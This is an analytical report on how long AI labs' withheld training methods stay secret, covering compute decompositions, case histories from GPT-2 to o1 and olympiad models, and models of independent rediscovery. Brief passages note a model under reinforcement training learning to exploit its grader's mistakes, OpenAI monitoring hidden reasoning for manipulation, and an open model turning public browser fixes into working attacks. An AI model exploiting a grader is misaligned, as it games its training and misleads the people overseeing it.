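Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Any other effect of size *e* on the log-odds is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10<sup>*e*/0.79</sup>. The period effect rose by 0.69 over the three periods, so shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. All of that gain came between the first and second periods.

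A Shapley decomposition then divided up the variation in scores. Compute and company effects overlap because some companies train much larger models than others, and the share each receives depends on which enters the calculation first. The decomposition therefore averages over every possible order. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation. Company effects explained 14–18% in the headline result and up to 34% in some subsets. Almost half of the variation was particular to individual models. Even after allowing for company and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Evidently, a lab that keeps its methods secret does not benefit equally from them in every model.

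The 80–90% figure comes from only two models, the best in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). In the equation, compute accounts for 77% of the performance of the first and 88% of the second. Mertens and colleagues also broke down the change between these two models, and did the same for the smallest models from large developers that score at least 15%. The contributions below are in log-odds and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

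| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B on these figures, which is more than enough to explain its higher score. Minitron 4B matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and company know-how contributed about as much to that reduction as shared progress did. A follower's task is more like Minitron's, because it has to match an existing model, usually with less compute. Know-how therefore probably matters more to the lag than the 80–90% figure suggests.

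### Problems with the split

The study provides little information about the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's company effect is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the compute efficiency of a small developer, but the standard error is 0.69. A 95% confidence interval would run from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times it. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is 4.6 times DeepSeek's when all 809 models are included, and 1.9 times when only large developers are. Neither estimate rules out the possibility that OpenAI has no advantage.

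The compute figures for OpenAI's models are another difficulty, because they are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai that the team describes as highly uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times Epoch AI's own rough guess for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which was released two months before GPT-4.5. But even if GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as estimated, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points of log-odds at the same slope.

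Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these estimates and again found that compute was the main factor. But the best remaining model was then DeepSeek V3, whose compute figure looks wrong. They put it at 10<sup>25.8</sup> operations, which is what their formula gives if all 671 billion of V3's parameters are counted. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a sixteenth as much, for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points by which V3 beat Llama 2 70B. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope, so 0.5 is not a proper estimate, but it shows that the repeated analysis supports their finding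 much less than it appears to.

A company effect is also a poor measure of secrecy. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest effects, each equivalent to about 60 times the compute efficiency of a small developer. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left with the larger model's help, and it published the method. Minitron's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so much of Nvidia's apparent advantage comes from a published method and uncounted compute.

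The most important limitation is the period covered. The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because the team could not count the compute those models use while answering. This excludes the models that used OpenAI's method for training reasoning models, the most valuable secret of those years. When the team put the ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale. Each company effect is also a single number for the whole period. If a lab discovered a powerful method in early 2025, only its last few models would benefit, and most of the gain would be counted as a model effect.

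Results from a single test may not carry over to other skills either. On a test of competition mathematics, compute's share at the frontier was lower (73–75%). Shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times more compute, compared with 7.5 times, and the spread in efficiency between individual models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works especially well in mathematics, so know-how could well matter more there than on a broad test of knowledge.

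### How labs with few chips keep up

*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways in which a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

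Richer developers are probably better placed to invent new methods. A shortage of chips pushes researchers towards designs that use less compute, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods, including the transformer, save more compute the larger the model is. The leading American labs also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

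Rich and poor labs can replicate each other's methods, because researchers move between them and a rich lab can read whatever a poor one publishes. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, by which time the leader would have advanced further. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy what works.

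Epoch AI thinks distillation helps most, perhaps reducing the compute a follower needs several-fold, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. All three together would probably not make up for a tenfold gap. This judgement is tentative because the evidence is patchy, and DeepSeek-R1 is some evidence against it. R1 came within three points of o1 on the ECI a month after o1's full release, and used about a tenth of the compute if Epoch's guess for o1 is right.

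Followers can also devote a larger share of their compute to training. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Chinese labs have had fewer customers, as Interconnects points out, so more of their chips have been free for training. The gap in training compute is therefore smaller than the gap in total compute.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) reports an approximately 2.5-fold gain in "overall scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the usual formula. If the 2.5-fold gain holds at that scale, Moonshot could now train an equally good model with about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

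Moonshot reported the figure itself and credits it to two new architectural components, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. It had published both components before K3 came out, and one of them builds on academic work from late 2024, so any other lab could have adopted them. The figure therefore shows how much one follower's methods improved in a year, but not that Moonshot gained 2.5-fold on its rivals.

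### Turning an efficiency advantage into months

A follower that lacks a method can sometimes make up for it with more compute. How long this takes gives an upper limit on the secrecy delay. Suppose that reaching some capability takes *C* operations with the secret method and *kC* without it. Suppose also that the follower's effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor *g* each year. If the follower can afford *C* now, it will be able to afford *kC* after *t* years, where *g<sup>t</sup>* = *k*. Taking logarithms gives

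*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

The growth rate *g* includes better chips, more chips and better methods other than the secret one. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A follower whose computing power grew that fast and whose methods improved 2.5-fold a year, as Moonshot's did, would have *g* = 10. If its computing power grew only 60% a year, *g* would be 4. For comparison, the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

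| Efficiency gain from the secret (*k*) | Maximum delay at *g* = 10 | Maximum delay at *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2.5 | 4.8 months | 7.9 months |
| 3 | 5.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 13.9 months |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 19.9 months |

These are maximums because the follower may learn the method before it has enough compute to reach the same capability without it. The delay ends when either happens. If a secret method cuts the compute needed threefold but a rival rediscovers it in two months, the rival is delayed by about two months at most, whatever the value of *g*.

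The same formula gives the lag caused by a shortage of compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be 12 months behind at *g* = 10, or 20 at *g* = 4. If the leader also had a secret method that tripled its effective compute, the lag would be 18 months at *g* = 10, or 29 at *g* = 4. The best followers actually trail by four to eight months, which corresponds to a total disadvantage in effective compute of 1.6-fold to 4.6-fold.

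Followers must therefore be making up much of the difference, through distillation, by putting more of their chips into training, or because the leaders' methods reach them quickly. Subtracting the effect of compute from the measured lag can't show how much delay secrecy causes, because the effect of compute alone is larger than the lag and the result would be negative. Without secrecy, followers might still be several months closer to the leaders.

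### Where the conversion fails

Developers get chips in large batches and commit them to runs that last for months, so their available compute doesn't grow smoothly, as the formula assumes. A follower that has slightly less compute than it needs may have to wait for the next data centre, which can add months to the delay. The gain *k* is also not fixed. If a method saves more at larger scales, a value measured on small models will understate the gain at the frontier.

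Export policy affects *g* directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips, if the United States exported them in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would reduce the lag due to compute and shorten the delay from any secret method that compute can replace. But it would lengthen the delay that secrecy adds for a method that compute cannot replace, because secrecy delays a follower most when it already has its chips.

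Reasoning training is the clearest example of a method whose gains developers could not feasibly match by adding compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, in February 2025. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points below o1, which had come out two months before. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

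Because models with and without reasoning improve at different rates, the delay has no fixed length. If models without reasoning had continued from GPT-4.5 at 6 points a year, they would have matched o1 about 12 months after its release. The delay would have been 19 months for GPT-5 and almost three years for Claude Fable 5. The extrapolation is crude, since leading labs have largely stopped building their best models without reasoning. But a developer that never learned the method would have fallen further behind every year, even if it steadily added chips.

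DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. It had worked out how to train a reasoning model, using far less compute than it would have needed to get similar results without one.

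## How quickly have particular withheld methods been matched?

DeepSeek's four months comes from one of a handful of dated cases in which a lab announced a model, withheld some of what went into it, and others later produced a comparable one. The first match came after about six months for GPT-2, seven for GPT-3, nine to twelve for GPT-4 and two to four for OpenAI's o1. An open-weight model took a little over four months to match the mathematical-olympiad models of July 2025. All of these intervals are capability lags, so they include the time followers spent getting chips and building teams. That time can be substantial. OpenAI published most of GPT-3's method, yet an open copy still took almost two years, longer than in any of the other cases.

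### GPT-2: two students, six months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. It released the weights of only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It described the architecture and general method in a paper, but withheld the training code, the dataset and several of the settings. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed, with the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

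Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with a transformer, spent about 200 hours replicating GPT-2 1.5B, mostly in April and May. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he puts his out-of-pocket cost at €600–800. The training run took about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper, such as how to join separate texts and how to change the learning rate during training.

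The copy was the same size as GPT-2 but performed much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.8 on one standard text collection, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109 on another, compared with 9. In *Addendum*, Leahy attributes the difference to the training setup and settings, and doubts that the copy wrote any better than the smallest version of GPT-2. Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix but decided not to release the model after talking to other researchers.

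Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 in August, six months after OpenAI announced it. They had no experience of language modelling either. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. They rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done, and guessed at the cleaning rules. Google again provided the computing time, worth about $50,000. The copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

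Leahy had plenty of hardware, so a lack of it can't explain why his attempt failed and the Brown students' worked. The students had working code and settings from a related project, which made up for most of what OpenAI had withheld. With OpenAI's own code and data, a student with free hardware could probably have trained a good copy within weeks, so secrecy may account for most of the six months. That share would be lower if compute hadn't been cheap enough for Google to give away.

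By the time OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, other groups had released bigger models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that motivated actors can replicate a language model without access to the original. Five years later, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### GPT-3: a published method and a two-year wait

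OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training process and settings in a May 2020 paper, but withheld the weights and training software and sold access to the model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces what happened next in nine case studies, drawing on interviews and correspondence with about 30 experts.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. The first successful deliberate copy was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which Cottier counts as equal. Researchers could get the weights on request. Cottier estimates that Meta spent $1.7 million on compute for the final training run and $6 million in total including experiments,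 compared with $12 million and $49 million for OpenAI. Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient, and could use public tools and advice that had not existed in 2020.

Meta spent little of the 23 months working on OPT. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, Cottier puts the project's length at 78 days, including 33 days of training, and says that Meta then waited four months to publish. About 16 months had therefore passed before the project began.

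Cottier concludes that a lack of compute held followers back most, and a lack of engineering expertise second. Algorithmic knowledge was not a serious obstacle, because most of it was public. DeepMind and Google were exceptions, since they already had the chips, engineers and data. They did not know that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful, or that the gains from making models larger were so predictable. Cottier's best guess is that learning of GPT-3's existence brought their work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

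The study also contains some rare direct estimates of secrecy delay:

| What followers lacked | Who was delayed | Estimated delay (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Open training code | Meta, OPT-175B | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Open training code | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
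| The GPT-3 paper and the earlier papers on scaling (hypothetical) | Every other developer | 6 months (1 to 18 months) |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the intervals are wide. Cottier separately estimated, mainly from the trend in training compute, that GPT-3 arrived 11 months early (5 to 17), which is roughly comparable to the six months in the last row. If the estimates are roughly right, lacking the code delayed a well-funded lab by weeks, while concealing the result itself could have delayed rivals by half a year. A lab gives up that longer delay when it announces a model, however little it publishes about the method.

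Delaying a model's announcement can keep its training methods secret for a while. Cottier thinks OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### GPT-4: nine to twelve months for a rival, sixteen for open weights

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both the training method and the weights. Outsiders could still pay to use the model, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives its scores, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The best language model from another developer had scored 70.7%. OpenAI also disclosed that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. Rivals therefore had a score to aim for and a reason to trust small experiments as a guide to large ones.

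Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, ten days short of a year after GPT-4. Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it the first model to beat GPT-4 consistently on benchmarks, although the scores were Anthropic's own. Three weeks later it took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus* (2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4 soon regained the lead. Google arguably matched GPT-4 earlier, since it announced Gemini Ultra with comparable scores in December 2023 and released it in February 2024. The first match therefore came after nine to twelve months.

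Neither Anthropic nor Google explained its method or said what it had spent. Anthropic employed people who had worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, so some know-how may have come with them. But both companies were also capable of working out a recipe themselves.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is usually named as the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reaches the same result using WeirdML, a test of unfamiliar machine-learning problems. Cloutier and colleagues use a composite score that rates Llama lower. They date the first open match for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

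*Things that confuse me about the current AI market* argues that Llama's generation of models did not depend on secret methods, because Meta got a model better than GPT-4 with a plain architecture close to GPT-3's, at a somewhat higher compute cost. This is good evidence that nobody needed OpenAI's secrets to reach GPT-4's level by mid-2024. But the secrets may still have been valuable, since they may have let OpenAI get there earlier and with fewer chips. Meta managed without them when it had a larger budget and 16 more months.

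### What outsiders knew about o1

Rumours about OpenAI's reasoning method circulated for almost ten months before anyone could use it. In November 2023, during the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff had warned the board about a discovery called Q\*, a story Hetzner (2023) repeated the next day in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* adds that the system could solve simple mathematics problems, and that a source for The Verge denied the board had received a letter about the discovery. A rival would have learned from these reports that OpenAI had made progress on mathematics and thought it important, but not how OpenAI had made that progress.

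In July, Reuters published a more detailed report, *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), which revealed that Q\* was now called Strawberry and involved a special way of post-training a model. One source likened it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022, in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reach the right answer. Reuters also wrote that the details were a tightly kept secret even inside OpenAI. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati then reported in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that the launch could come in the autumn.

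OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) confirmed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. It also showed that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on a single attempt, o1-preview 45% and the unreleased full o1 74%.

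Users could see only a summary of o1's chain of thought, though they paid for the hidden text, as Willison notes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI's reasons for hiding it included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. Hiding it made it harder for a rival to train on o1's reasoning, but OpenAI published a handful of complete examples, which showed the model checking its work, noticing errors and changing approach. Members of the o1 team also gave interviews. The summary of one, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

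By the autumn of 2024, a competent follower knew the family of methods, the stage of training at which to use them, what good output looked like, and that using more compute improved the results. OpenAI had withheld the reward, the algorithm, the practice problems and the amount of compute. Its disclosures were consistent with several quite different designs, such as training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or searching through many possible next steps as AlphaGo does.

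### What DeepSeek published

Partial matches came quickly. On 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek put its R1-Lite-Preview model online and reported scores above o1-preview's in competition mathematics. Alibaba released the weights of a similar model, QwQ-32B-Preview, eight days later. Both were weaker than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions.

The fuller match came on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, when two Chinese companies announced new models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. Both companies published reports describing the training, but only DeepSeek released the weights. Both claimed results comparable to the full o1's in mathematics and code.

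*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model and gave it no human examples of reasoning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, code and logic. A set of rules marked each answer right or wrong. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final result between the proper markers.

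An algorithm called group relative policy optimization turns these scores into changes to the model. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer *i*, and A<sub>i</sub> is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, which is one reason the choice of practice problems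 matters.

DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. During training, the model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME, slightly above the score OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try alternatives without being told to. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade the reasoning because it had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

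R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It next fine-tuned the model on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that included human preferences. DeepSeek put the chip time for all training after the base model at $294,000, and for the base model's final training run at about $5.6 million. Neither figure covers salaries or earlier experiments.

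Moonshot's broadly similar recipe also rewarded correct final answers and used no step-by-step graders or tree search. Two teams published such similar designs on the same day, which suggests that the idea was not very hard to find once o1 had shown that something like it worked.

### Why a matching score does not prove a matching method

OpenAI has never published o1's training method, so nobody outside the company can check how closely DeepSeek matched it. Both companies used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and their models correct themselves in recognisably the same way. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and using a learned scoring function to choose among them. DeepSeek kept this kind of function out of its reasoning training. That is at least one sign of a difference, but it is unknown whether OpenAI used such a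 function to train o1 or only to pick answers afterwards.

Models with similar scores on a few tests can still differ in how they were trained and what they can do. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 had not fully caught up on WeirdML. If OpenAI's method worked better on unfamiliar problems or used less compute, DeepSeek could have matched the best-known results without discovering the more valuable parts of that method. This distinction may matter little for safety, since a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a follower reaches it by a different method, but it matters a great deal for judging how well a lab has kept its secrets.

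The 130 days also include time that secrecy did not cause. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released only in late December 2024. Even if OpenAI had published everything in September, DeepSeek would have had to wait for V3 or use an older, weaker base model. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement-learning algorithm earlier in 2024, before o1-preview came out, so it did not have to develop it afterwards. A secrecy delay of one to three months seems more likely than four, though this is a guess from the order of events.

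The lead was much longer if measured from OpenAI's own discovery. Nearly 14 months passed between the first reports of Q\* and the release of R1. OpenAI had not finished the method in November 2023, but its staff already thought it a breakthrough, and for most of that time its rivals could learn about it only from newspaper stories.

### Olympiad mathematics, and the search for a case from 2026

The kind of reinforcement learning used to train R1 needs answers that a program can check. The International Mathematical Olympiad asks for full proofs, which are much harder to grade automatically. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini Deep Think, whose solutions the olympiad's own graders had marked. Both companies published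 the proofs but described their methods only in general terms, mentioning new reinforcement-learning techniques and more computation at the time of answering.

The two companies must have developed their methods in parallel, because both models had to be ready before the contest. The two-day gap therefore doesn't measure how fast a secret spreads. A frontier lab's secret may give it no lead over a rival working on the same problem.

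The first open-weight match seems to have been DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. It also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek described its method, which was to train one model to grade proofs, check that the faults the grader found were real, and then reward a second model for proofs the grader rated highly. The result is somewhat weaker evidence than a score from the contest itself, because the problems and solutions had been public for four months.

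A comparable case from 2026 is harder to find because labs now disclose so little. Outsiders often cannot tell which method a follower would have to match, only when each lab reached a given capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb pairs each leading open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months. That index favors open-weight models, and CAISI's tests put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

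Hacking comes closest to a case that involves a specific skill. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. When Epoch AI gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It is not publicly known which training methods gave the closed models this skill, or whether Z.ai used the same ones.

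### The intervals side by side

| Model and date of announcement | What the lab withheld | First match | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Larger weights, code, data, some settings | Brown University students, 6 months | The same |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weights and code, but not the main method | DeepMind's Gopher, 7 months | Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months (weights on request) |
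| GPT-4, March 2023 | Weights and nearly all of the method | Google or Anthropic, 9 to 12 months | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Weights, method, raw reasoning | DeepSeek, 2.3 months in mathematics | DeepSeek-R1, 4.3 months |
| Olympiad models, July 2025 | Weights and method | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2 days apart | DeepSeekMath-V2, 4.3 months |

The time to an open-weight match tracks the cost of compute more closely than the degree of secrecy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each required a pretraining run that few organisations could afford, and the open matches took 16 months or more, even though OpenAI had published the main method for GPT-3 and almost nothing for GPT-4. GPT-2 was cheap to copy. The reasoning and olympiad methods could be added to a base model that the follower was already building, and their open matches took a little over four months. Five cases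 show only a pattern, but it fits Cottier's finding that compute was the main obstacle. It also suggests that the intervals since 2024 are shorter more because the kind of method changed than because matching became faster in general.

All five methods in the table were eventually matched. The table leaves out methods that no one has matched yet and methods that outsiders have never heard of. Suppose that a lab has ten secrets, that rivals match five of them after six months each, and that the other five are still unmatched after two years. The average for the matched five is six months, but the average for all ten is at least 15 months. The table also favours famous results, which attract imitators. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped up its followers. An unpublicised improvement in data filtering could well stay secret for longer.

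Some of the recorded dates are too late, because followers keep secrets too. The public learned of Gopher only when DeepMind chose to publish, a year after training it. If other labs matched GPT-4 or o1 internally and released the result later or not at all, the first matches came earlier than the table shows.

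## Why do separate labs find the same methods?

AI labs often find the same methods independently because they read the same research, run into the same obstacles and learn from each other's products what is possible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same olympiad score two days apart, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar recipes for reasoning models on the same day. How long a method stays secret depends mainly on how many people are looking for it and whether they know there is something to find. In two cases from cryptography, the dates of both the secret and the public discovery are known. British government mathematicians secretly discovered public-key methods one to five years before public researchers did. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept an attack on ciphers secret for about sixteen years before it was discovered publicly. AI labs now work in conditions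 closer to those of the public-key case, but some of their methods leave no trace that a rival could notice.

### What the labs have in common

Nearly all the leading labs train transformers on similar chips, with text from the internet. They compare their models on the same benchmarks, so they have the same targets and can see when an idea has worked. They also face the same problems at about the same time, such as running out of good training text or of ways to get more from a larger model. Even the richest labs follow the academic literature, as Epoch AI notes, so an idea from a university can reach all of them in the same week.

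In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley gives similar reasons why separate inventors arrive at the same invention. Inventors build on the same earlier work, and changes in demand or cheaper materials make an idea worth trying for many of them at once. He adds that inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment, which nobody else was likely to repeat.

### How common is multiple discovery?

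Historians call it multiple discovery when two or more people independently arrive at a similar theory or invention, often at about the same time (Ione, 1999, *Multiple Discovery*). The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 150 cases in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to an article quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). Examples include the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine. Merton (1963) pointed out that engineers, lawyers, historians, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all independently noticed the pattern over the previous century and a half.

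Merton went further and proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. His evidence includes many discoveries by the physicist Henry Cavendish that remained unknown after Cavendish's death and that other people made again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

Critics have two objections to such lists. One is that many entries look less alike on inspection. Two people can reach what sounds like the same idea by different paths and describe it in different words, and social scientists have argued for decades about where to draw the line, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The other objection is that a list of successes has no denominator. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, therefore looks at studies that start from a whole population of ideas:

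- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it of their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project.
- Structural biologists file finished protein models confidentially before they publish, so duplicated work leaves a record. Separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases.
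- Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents applied for over a similar period.

If a discoverer drops an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the idea has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years. If these figures are right, Merton was wrong about most discoveries. However, Clancy concludes that rediscovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and the methods AI labs most want to protect are ideas like that. The figures also come mostly from open science, where others stop looking once a discovery is published. They keep looking if it stays secret, so rediscovery should then be more common than these studies suggest.

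### How long until the first rival succeeds?

Suppose that *n* labs search for a method independently and that each would need *T* years on average. If each lab's chance of success is the same every month, the labs' chances add up, and the first success takes *T*/*n* years on average. For five labs that would each need an average of three years, that is 36/5 = 7.2 months.

The actual wait could easily be much shorter or longer. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time *t* is e<sup>−*nt*/*T*</sup>, which for these five labs is 50% after five months and 19% after a year. The formula covers only the first success. Any particular lab still needs three years on average, and the last of the five needs almost seven. If each lab that finds the method also keeps it secret, a careless developer may wait far longer than 7.2 months.

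Real searches differ from this model in several ways. Part of each lab's three years may be work that luck can't shorten, such as a three-month training run, and adding labs doesn't reduce that part. The labs may also all wrongly believe that a certain approach can't work, in which case none will try it until something changes their minds. This delay is the same for five labs as for one. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of each difference.

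| Labs searching | Independent search, 3 years each | Same, but 3 months of it is a training run | Independent search after a 2-year shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 36 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 19.5 months | 42 months |
| 5 | 7.2 months | 9.6 months | 31.2 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 6.3 months | 27.6 months |

If labs share a blind spot, doubling their number from five to ten saves less than four months out of 31. Labs that hire from the same universities and read the same papers probably share several blind spots.

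### Knowing that it can be done

Secrecy about whether a method exists causes more delay than secrecy about its details. A lab may assign a whole team to the search after seeing a rival's product, but only one researcher if it just suspects the method is possible. If each of the five labs puts in a tenth of the effort, and its chance of success falls in proportion, the expected wait rises from 7.2 months to six years.

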